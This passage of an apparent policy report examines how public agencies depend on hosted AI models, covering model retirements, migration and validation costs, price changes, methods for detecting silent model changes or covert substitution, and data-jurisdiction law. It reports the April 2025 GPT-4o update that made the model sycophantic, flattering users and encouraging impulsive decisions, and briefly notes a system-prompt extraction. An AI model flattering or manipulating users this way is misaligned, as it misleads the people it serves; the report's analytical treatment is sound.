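| Scored the output of language models | 61 |
| Measured toxicity in online discussion, for social science | 50 |
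| Removed toxic text from language models' training data | 29 |

The 140 papers in the last three groups used Perspective to take measurements, so any error in its scores passed into their findings. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. It announced updates in an online group but admitted that these announcements could not cover every update.

Hartmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that measured the effect. In 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of test prompts. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. While the service runs, researchers can use the current version to score old and new material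 together. After it closes on 31 December they can't, and nobody will be able to reproduce the published results.

Hartmann and colleagues have preserved part of the record by publishing scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to human labellers. Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside Meta, is a precedent for a less disruptive exit, since it moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

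The study covers research, so it is not evidence that any public service failed. An emergency call centre can't wait for a new tool, as researchers usually can. Perspective was also free, and a government with a paid contract has more bargaining power than Perspective's users had. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

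Even so, the closure weakens the common reassurance that a large company won't abandon a product many people rely on. It also raises a problem for public bodies that researchers don't have, because people can challenge official decisions years later. Suppose an agency's chatbot blocks a message in 2026 and the sender complains in 2028. If the filter's model no longer exists, the agency can't run the message again. It can explain the decision only if it stored the score, the cut-off and the model's version at the time.

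### What a forced migration requires

Changing a model's name in a program takes a minute. The agency then has to set new thresholds, measure the new model's errors, obtain legal approval and possibly run a tender.

Perspective's scores illustrate why old thresholds don't carry over. Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If a message scores 0.8 and we read that as a probability, the odds that it is toxic are 4 to 1, but only in a stream of text that is half toxic. On a government chatbot where 2% of messages are toxic, the odds are much lower:

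4 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.082, or a probability of about 7.5%

A replacement calibrated to the chatbot's real traffic would give this message a score of 0.075, even if its assessment of the text matched Perspective's exactly. An agency that kept its old cut-off of 0.7 would stop blocking such messages, and the system would not report an error.

Validation takes longer than setting thresholds. To estimate the share of harmful messages that a filter misses, the agency needs roughly this many harmful examples:

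*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 / *e*)²

Here *p* is the share of harmful messages the filter is expected to miss, *e* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the agency expects the filter to miss 10% and wants to know this to within two percentage points, it needs about 865 harmful messages. If 2% of traffic is harmful, it must read about 43,000 randomly chosen messages to find that many. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 360 hours, or twice as long if two people check every message. An agency that has kept labelled examples, as GovTech has for retraining LionGuard, can skip most of this work.

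The best test is to run the old model and its replacement on the same live messages and study where they disagree, which is possible only until the old model retires. Microsoft makes replacements available for testing about 90 days before a retirement, but normally only about 30 days before in Azure Government. US agencies can test earlier in Microsoft's commercial cloud, but perhaps not with real emergency calls or police records.

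Models that write text need a different kind of check. news.baeke.info (2026), summarizing Microsoft's migration guidance, warns that a replacement model can leave out data fields or write longer, more hedged summaries without crashing. In emergency triage, the missing data could include the caller's address.

An accurate replacement model can still fail legal approval because of where it processes data. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the operator of a family wellness app explained that it had to process its data in Canada, but the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, in Europe or on a global endpoint. According to the notice, the old model would enter a limited extension period on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* date the start of Canadian processing for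 one newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 9 November. A public body with the same requirement would have had no approved replacement from Google to test before 20 October.

Procurement varies most. If the existing contract covers all of the vendor's models, the agency may not need to buy anything. If the best replacement comes from another company, it may need a new tender, unless it negotiated an exit clause that provides for the change. The durations below are assumptions for a medium-sized agency that does the steps one after another:

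| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the program and set thresholds | 1 week | 3 weeks |
| Validate the new model | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Legal and data protection review | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Total under the existing contract | 6 weeks (42 days) | 15 weeks (105 days) |
| New tender, if needed | None | 26 weeks |
| Total with a new tender | Does not apply | 41 weeks (287 days) |

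If the switch takes longer than the notice period, the service has no model until the switch is finished. In the quick case, an agency finishes 18 days before an Anthropic retirement but 13 days after a 29-day deadline like Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the slow case under an existing contract, 60 days' notice leaves a gap of 45 days, while OpenAI's six months leaves none. Of the notice periods in the table, only Microsoft's is long enough for a new tender, and only if the agency starts planning well before the 60-day reminder.

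An agency can shorten the gap by starting before the announcement, and vendors retire models often enough to justify this. GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months at OpenAI. A service that runs for ten years on models that each last 18 months has to migrate about six times. Migration is closer to regular maintenance than to an emergency, and an agency that budgets for it every year will probably cope with most retirements. OpenAI also sells some customers dedicated capacity on a model after its shutdown date, but it doesn't guarantee this or publish a price.

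### What a hosted model costs

Vendors charge by the token, for both input and output. The yearly cost is

*C* = *R* × (*t*ᵢₙ × *p*ᵢₙ + *t*ₒᵤₜ × *p*ₒᵤₜ)

where *R* is the number of requests, *t* is the average number of tokens per request and *p* is the price per token, with separate figures for input and output.

A filter that embeds 100 million short messages a year, at 40 tokens each, would use 4 billion tokens. OpenAI charges $0.13 per million tokens for text-embedding-3-large, according to gentic.news, and an embedding has no output tokens to pay for, so the year's bill would be $520.

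A language model that triages emergency calls costs more. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If it reads 2,000 tokens per call for its instructions and the transcript, and produces 500 for its reasoning and answer, each call would cost 0.8 cents for input and 1 cent for output. A million calls would cost $18,000.

That figure assumes one request per call, made when the call ends. A system that prompts the dispatcher during the call has to reread the growing transcript each time. If it makes 18 requests per call, averaging 1,700 input and 100 output tokens each, a million calls produce 18 million requests and cost $158,400 before any discount for repeated text. The number of requests per call can therefore affect the cost more than the choice of model.

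To compare these bills with self-hosting, suppose that two servers with graphics processors cost $20,000 each per year, including electricity, and that part of an engineer's time costs $60,000. These are assumptions, and the true costs vary a great deal between countries. The fixed cost *F* is then $100,000 a year, and self-hosting becomes cheaper once the number of requests passes

*R** = *F* / (*t*ᵢₙ × *p*ᵢₙ + *t*ₒᵤₜ × *p*ₒᵤₜ)

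| Workload | Hosted, per year | Self-hosted, per year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, 100 million messages | $520 | $100,000 | 19 billion messages |
| Triage, 1 million calls, one request each | $18,000 | $100,000 | 5.6 million calls |
| Triage, 1 million calls, 18 requests each | $158,400 | $100,000 | About 630,000 calls |

The filter's vendor could raise its price 190-fold before the agency would save money by running its own model. A small open embedding model needs much less hardware, but even a $5,000-a-year server would cost almost ten times as much as the hosted service. For triage, whether self-hosting saves money depends on volume. Britain's 101 line, with 20 million calls a year, would pass the break-even point even with one request per call, although it would probably need more than two servers. The comparison also assumes that a model the agency can run itself would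 triage calls as well as Google's does.

### Whether price is a serious risk

The price of a given level of ability has fallen, but the newest models in some product lines cost more than the ones they replaced. The table shows the cost of the one-request triage example on several Google models. The older prices come from changelogs-info.pages.dev, an unofficial list. The price of Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, and the Gemini 4 prices come from Releasebot.

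| Model | Released | Price per million tokens, input / output | One million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | $1.25 / $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.07 / $0.30 | $290 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | $0.50 / $3.00 | $2,500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | $1.50 / $9.00 | $7,500 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 2026 | $1.50 / $7.50 | $6,750 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | $4.00 / $20.00 | $18,000 |

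Gemini 1.5 Pro was Google's top model in early 2024. Less than two years later, Gemini 3 Flash was much more capable and cost half as much for the same work. But the Flash line, which Google sells as its fast, affordable option, became about 26 times as expensive between May 2024 and May 2026. The real increase is probably larger, because the newer models also use output tokens for reasoning.

An agency that is satisfied with an old, cheap model cannot keep it once the company retires it. When Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, it suggested Gemini 3.5 Flash or the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a replacement. Customers could avoid the higher price by choosing Flash-Lite, but they had to test a new model either way. Customers usually have to change models to benefit from falling prices, which also means more testing.

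A bill can also rise while the list price stays the same. On 15 December 2026, Google will route requests for Gemini 4 Argon, a model it released in October, to Gemini 4 Carbon. Both models have the same rates, but Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens. If the triage system's output grew from 500 to 800 tokens per call, its yearly bill would rise from $18,000 to $24,000. In January 2027, Google Cloud will also start charging extra for storing repeated input with newer models, which the simple formula does not include.

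Prices can also rise when an introductory offer ends. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November 2026 at $2 and $10 per million tokens, and doubled both prices on 1 December. From then on, an agency's budget based on the launch price would have covered only half the cost, though Google had announced the end date at launch.

Governments have received much steeper discounts. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that each agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year. The offer was for office staff and did not include an endpoint for building a safety service, and the vendor was domestic. But any government faces a similar risk, because an agency that reorganises its work around a nearly free product has a weak bargaining position when the year ends. Basing the decision to adopt the product on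 its normal list price would be safer.

Price is a minor risk for a filter like LionGuard 2, since even a tenfold increase would bring the example's bill to only $5,200 a year. It matters more for a service that calls a large model many times per incident, where a doubling could cost as much as several members of staff. In most cases, though, a model's retirement costs more than a price increase. At $50 an hour, the 360 hours of labelling in the validation example cost $18,000, as much as a year of the simple triage service and about 35 times the filter's yearly bill.

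## Undisclosed changes behind an unchanged model name

Vendors announce retirements and most price increases, but they can also change a model without changing its name or endpoint. Jigsaw updated Perspective this way, without version numbers, and language model vendors have done the same. After such a change, the error rates an agency measured for a safety filter before launch may no longer apply.

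### What can change

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes a model name as a route to a service that the vendor assembles from many parts when a request arrives. The vendor can change each part on its own schedule.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor trains the model further on new examples | Different answers to the same question |
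| System prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor adds to every request | A new rule about tone or forbidden topics | More refusals, or more agreement with the user |
| Vendor's own filters | A stricter classifier for dangerous requests | The service blocks requests that used to work |
| Numerical precision | The vendor stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory (quantization) | Small differences that are hard to see |
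| Routing | Some requests go to another version or another model | Results that vary by user, region or time of day |
| Hardware and serving software | New chips or faster code | Slightly different probabilities, and occasionally a serious fault |

Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the same year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran three times on the social network X with an altered system prompt, because of rogue employees or faulty updates.

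Most changes are probably routine maintenance, such as blocking a new jailbreak or moving customers to newer chips. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines covert substitution as serving a different model from the one the customer pays for, usually a smaller or quantized one that costs less to run. A contract may allow maintenance but would hardly allow substitution. Both can worsen the filter's error rate equally, but substitution is harder to detect because the vendor has a reason to hide it.

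### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known undisclosed change is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The new version was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions.

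OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy down. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

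On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under that name in about a year, and it didn't announce this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They had few ways to find out what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the model into revealing its system prompt and then compared it with the prompt OpenAI used after the rollback.

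The update went to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention the dated GPT-4o versions it sells to developers, so the episode isn't evidence that a pinned version changed. It is good evidence that a vendor's own tests can miss an obvious change in behaviour, and a public body therefore shouldn't rely on those tests to protect its service.

### How a small shift changes a filter's errors

A change that no user would notice can still matter for a filter, because the filter turns a score into a decision to block or allow. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 0.50. The scores of unsafe messages follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The filter misses the unsafe messages in the lower tail:

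P(score < 0.50) = Φ((0.50 − 0.70) / 0.12) = Φ(−1.67) ≈ 4.8%

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If a change at the vendor lowers the average to 0.65, the filter misses Φ(−1.25), or about 10.6%, of unsafe messages. Out of 10,000 unsafe messages, that is 1,056 missed instead of 478.

An ordinary dashboard would not reveal this. If 2% of messages are unsafe and the scores of safe messages stay the same, the overall average score falls by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The agency could restore the old miss rate by lowering its cut-off to 0.45, but the filter would then block more safe messages. If their scores average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the share blocked would rise from 0.6% to 2.3%.

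To notice the shift, the agency needs messages it already knows are unsafe. With about 90 of them in each period, it could compare average scores and detect a fall of 0.05 about 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. If it counted misses instead, it would need about 330 in each period. It would need fewer messages if it sent the same ones both times, because the differences between messages would then cancel out.

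LionGuard 2 is exposed to this problem because it uses OpenAI embeddings. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a similar design. They trained a simple toxicity classifier on embeddings from small open-weight models, then added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update. The classifier's ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 85% to about 50%, which is chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes, so an agency that monitored only confidence could have missed the failure.

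The noise was larger than it looks, however. Its standard deviation was 0.02 in each of 896 numbers, which adds up to a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60. The embedding itself has a length of 1, so noise of that size turns it by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues didn't test a real vendor update, and they list the size of real shifts as unknown. Their experiment is a useful warning of what such a failure would look like, but it doesn't measure how likely one is.

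GovTech could check an embedding endpoint quite directly by storing the embeddings of 300 fixed texts, requesting them again every day, and measuring how much they have changed. At 40 tokens per text, this would cost about $0.57 a year. The check should allow for tiny differences, because repeated requests don't return exactly the same numbers. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer embedded the same text repeatedly with text-embedding-3-small and got similarities of at least 0.999997, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

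### Referential stability

A hosted model's name doesn't show whether a security report applies to the version in use. For ordinary software, a report can identify the program by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Altering the file changes the hash, so readers can check the reported hash against that of their own copy.

Ristea and Mavroudis call the missing property referential stability. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name, and let *r* be the mechanism that leads from it to a configuration *s*. The identifier is stable over a context *C* if every observation *c* in that context leads to the same configuration:

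stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) means that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for all *c* in *C*

The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. A name might be stable for one customer over a day but not over a year.

A safety claim is bound if its identifier is stable over the context in which people will use the claim, and unbound otherwise. Suppose an agency finds in March that a filter catches 95% of threats, and an auditor wants to use that figure in September. If the filter's name still reliably leads to the March configuration, the claim is bound, though it could still be wrong if the original test was poor. If the auditor can't recover that configuration, the claim is unbound. The 95% figure may still be correct, but the auditor would have to repeat the test to find out.

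The same problem arises when a customer keeps the same model but changes platforms, for instance from OpenAI to Azure, because the two companies may run it differently under the same name. The agency should test the filter again after the move.

### What OpenAI's fingerprints prove

OpenAI's older developer interface returns a short code called a system fingerprint with each response. OpenAI's documentation describes it as identifying the backend configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether customers could use it as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They kept the prompt, settings and account the same.

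| Model name | Pinned version | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | No | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Yes | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | No | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Yes | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Yes | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Yes | 77 | 14.8% |

They concluded that none of the six names resolved stably, including the four pinned versions. Even the steadiest produced 37 fingerprints in two months.

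This doesn't prove that the models behaved differently. The fingerprint is a label that OpenAI assigns, and the company doesn't publish exactly what it covers. New chips or serving software could change it while the weights stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations, and the fingerprints can't show which differences are material. An unchanged fingerprint would also be weak evidence that nothing had changed, since OpenAI decides which changes affect it.

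The fingerprints carry some information. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documented practice of routing the undated name there. The May and November versions shared none with any other name. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a customer can't use the fingerprint to confirm that it is still using the system it tested. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

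### Log-probability tracking

A customer has to measure a model's output to find out whether it has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do this. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some vendors return the logarithms of the highest ones. Further training or quantization usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift these numbers even when the prompt is unrelated to the change.

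The numbers also vary when nothing has changed, because vendors process requests in batches and on different chips. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Vendors return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Collect *N* responses in each of two periods. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest log probability in that response.
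3. For each token *i*, calculate its average log probability in each period, *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ.
4. Calculate the mean absolute difference across all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
5. Run a permutation test. Shuffle the 2*N* responses into two random groups, calculate *S* again, and repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the real one.

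Suppose three tokens average −0.20, −2.10 and −3.50 in the first week and −0.25, −1.80 and −3.90 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.40, so their mean, *S*, is 0.25. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value that high, the difference is hard to explain by chance, and the endpoint has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. It scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A test of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878 but would cost $332 a year per endpoint, compared with $0.14 for log-probability tracking with one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. All the methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, the fine-tuning technique from GovTech's LlamaGuard pilot, because it changes the weights much less.

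They then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. The table groups seven providers that host open-weight models. Tracking time is the total across all endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Tracking time | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hosts of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 | 1.1 |
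| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 | 0.0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models served by third parties. Open weights help keep a model stable only if the customer runs it. Another company hosting it can quantize it or change the software as freely as OpenAI can with its own models.

Chauvin and colleagues found no change in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis counted 129 fingerprints for the same name the following spring. The periods differ, but many of the fingerprint changes probably had little effect on the output. The field study would have missed small changes, however, because it reported a change only when *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

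None of the changes in this study has an official explanation. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so an alert should lead to a proper test of the filter.

Log-probability tracking also needs the vendor's cooperation. Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors' models. According to Cai and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock offered them in March 2025. Unless that has changed, the team behind GOV.UK Chat can't use this method on its filter.

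### B3IT, which needs only the output

In a 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues removed this limitation with B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), which uses only the tokens a model returns. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied, so even a slight change to the model can break the tie.

The effect depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the two leading tokens have raw scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ and the others are far behind, the probability of the first is

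P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*))

With a perfect tie, P is 0.5 at any temperature. If an update moves the scores apart by 0.01, P rises only to 0.5025 at *T* = 1, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At *T* = 0.001 it rises to 0.99995, so a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now almost always produces one. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become undetectable on ordinary prompts and very easy to detect on almost all border inputs.

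To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. It samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, then three times each at every later check. It uses several prompts because three samples from a prompt with two equally likely answers will all match a quarter of the time by chance.

In laboratory tests, B3IT scored 0.9 on the same scale and cost $2.20 a year per endpoint. The best earlier method that used only output scored 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight.

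One of the eight has a public explanation. The hosting company Together AI recorded in its changelog that on 29 January it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 73% to 78% of them, depending on their budget. The method also fails when a vendor hides the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

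### Tests for covert substitution

A dishonest host may replace the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test for this in October 2026. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and measures how surprising each of the endpoint's responses would be if that model had written it:

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

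Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. API-TAIL corrects for this by choosing the single temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the responses with *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate settings would produce. In the main tests, that meant more than five to eight out of 200.

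With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the API-TAIL test had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test was weaker at detecting an earlier release of the same model. In one setting, it caught the earlier release at most 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

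API-TAIL requires the auditor to have the weights of the advertised model, so it can't test OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models. The test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, has the same limitation because it ranks each response among many that the auditor generates locally. Both methods suit a government that pays another company to host an open-weight model.

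Cai and colleagues found that a host can evade several output-based tests just by quantizing the model. Classifiers trying to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The two models' scores on standard benchmarks were also close. Asking the model what it is doesn't help, because a system prompt can make it give a false name. When a quantized model answered only 20% of requests, a statistical comparison of the texts detected it no more often than chance.

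A host can also recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A test that sends the letter "x" every hour would be easy to spot. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest that auditors publish some of their prompts, so that others can repeat the test, and keep the rest private and change them regularly. If the public prompts give the old results and the private ones don't, the vendor may have adapted to the test. This method makes cheating harder, but it can't prove that a vendor is honest.

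### What attestation would add

Cryptographic attestation would let a customer check the model's configuration directly. The vendor runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the computer's operator can't secretly alter. At start-up, the hardware signs a report containing a hash of the software and the weights. The vendor's system then signs each response with a key tied to that report. An agency could save the report from the day it tested its filter and check every later response against it, without the vendor having to reveal the weights.

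With attestation, a safety claim would stay bound to the model for as long as the attestation report stayed the same, even if the vendor wanted to hide a change. The slowdown seems acceptable. When Cai and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, this protection reduced throughput by about 15% for a single request but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. They didn't test models large enough to need many processors.

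Attestation only works if the vendor takes part, and it moves some of the customer's trust to the chip maker. It also covers only the parts that the vendor includes in the report. If the vendor's router or content filter runs outside the sealed environment, changes to it don't appear in the report. Even a harmless software update produces a new report, and the agency still has to find out whether its filter's errors have changed. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of special hardware, are much too slow for emergency calls. Chauvin and colleagues noted in 2025 that one system needed several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

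Attestation is therefore worth asking for in future contracts. An agency can immediately start testing the filter regularly with its own labelled messages. These tests measure how many unsafe messages the filter misses, which is what the agency most needs to know.

### Fast patches and notice

Vendors have a good reason to resist strict limits on changes. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, delay leaves customers exposed, and advance notice of a fix could show attackers where the weakness is. A vendor may need to tighten its safeguards at short notice, as Anthropic did when it added a stricter classifier to Fable 5. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's quick change to the system prompt also reduced the harm while it prepared the full rollback. A rule requiring 30 days' notice for every change would have kept the sycophantic version running for another month.

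A vendor can fix a problem without advance notice and tell customers the same day which part it changed and what effects it expects. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. That promise covers the chatbot, so an agency that uses an endpoint would need the same commitment in its contract. The law may not require this disclosure. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose a "substantial modification", and a small change to a filter might not count as one.

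Vendors can also keep a pinned option while they patch the default version. They could give the weights, the system prompt and the content filter separate version numbers, so that a customer could keep the weights it had tested and still receive an urgent fix to the filter. But a customer on an old version keeps any flaw the vendor has fixed only in newer ones. The agency can weigh that risk against the risk of an untested model for most flaws, and upgrade once it has finished testing. If a flaw is severe, the vendor should be free to override the pin, provided it tells the agency immediately so that the agency can retest the filter or switch to its fallback.

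## Where the data is stored and whose law reaches it

The endpoint receives everything the service sends, even if the public body pins, tests and monitors the model. In emergency triage that includes callers' addresses and symptoms, and in police work it can include evidence. Vendors usually respond with a data residency promise, which covers the country where they store or process data. Most of these promises cover only part of what happens to the text.

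### Storage, processing, retention and jurisdiction

| Notion | Question | What a typical promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | In which country does the vendor keep saved copies? | The model may run in another country. |
| Processing | In which country is the computer that runs the model? | Support staff abroad may still have access. |
| Retention | How long does the vendor keep the text? | A court can order the vendor to keep it longer. |
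| Jurisdiction | Which states can compel the vendor to hand it over? | The location of the data doesn't settle this. |

These distinctions arose in Police Scotland's Digital Evidence Sharing Capability, a £33 million system for sharing CCTV footage, photographs and other evidence. Axon supplies the system and runs it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In June 2024 Computer Weekly's *Microsoft admits no guarantee of sovereignty for UK policing data* reported that Microsoft could not guarantee that this evidence would stay in Britain.

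According to the Scottish Police Authority's *FOI 2024/25-006* (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, Microsoft gave no guarantee for Microsoft 365, its office software. For Azure's core services, its standard terms promised to store data in the customer's chosen geography but did not promise to process it there. Microsoft offered Police Scotland an amendment that covered both storage and processing, with exceptions for network paths, services not tied to a region, and remote access by staff abroad with the customer's authorisation.

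The authority, which oversees the force, also objected that Microsoft treated the customer's signature on its general data agreement as consent to transfers abroad. Microsoft said case-by-case approval was unworkable. Owen Sayers, a security consultant who obtained much of the correspondence, argued that relying on the signature broke British law on police data. Microsoft replied that Police Scotland could use the system lawfully. Scotland's biometrics commissioner then called for a formal investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Scotland biometrics commish wants ICO to look into cops’ use of cloud*. The dispute was about what Microsoft could promise, and none of these accounts reports that US officials obtained any Scottish evidence.

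### Orders under the CLOUD Act

Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, US authorities can order a company within US jurisdiction to produce any data in its "possession, custody, or control", anywhere in the world. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explained how the act works in a letter of April 2024, published as an appendix to *FOI 2024/25-006*. US authorities can serve the order on a British subsidiary directly if US jurisdiction extends to it, or on its US parent if the parent controls the data. The police force or ambulance service that sent the data isn't a party to the order.

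The older route, a mutual legal assistance treaty, can take many months because one state asks another to obtain the evidence. Britain and the United States also have a data access agreement that lets US authorities serve orders on British providers, but not for data about people located in Britain. An order served on a US parent company under the CLOUD Act alone has no such exclusion, so the agreement doesn't fully protect the transcript of a call from Leeds.

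In May 2026 a French parliamentary inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon under oath about these orders (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, testified that a demand for content needs a judge's approval and probable cause to believe the data contains evidence of a serious crime. De Bilbao said Microsoft passes demands on to the customer and has promised in its contracts to contest them in court. However, a US court can forbid a company to tell its customer about a demand, and then the customer learns nothing until the restriction ends.

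### Surveillance under section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect communications without suspicion of a crime. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. A special court reviews the procedures and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies then pick targets, who must be foreigners believed to be outside the United States, and direct US communications and cloud providers to hand over the targets' communications. No judge approves the individual targets. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community.

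The customer normally learns nothing about these demands. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud told the French inquiry that US law prevents the company from discussing them, and that its transparency report gives their number only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives remain binding until they expire. Providers can challenge them before the special court, which can hold those that disobey in contempt. The court reportedly gave its last one-year approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is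 a foreign power or its agent.

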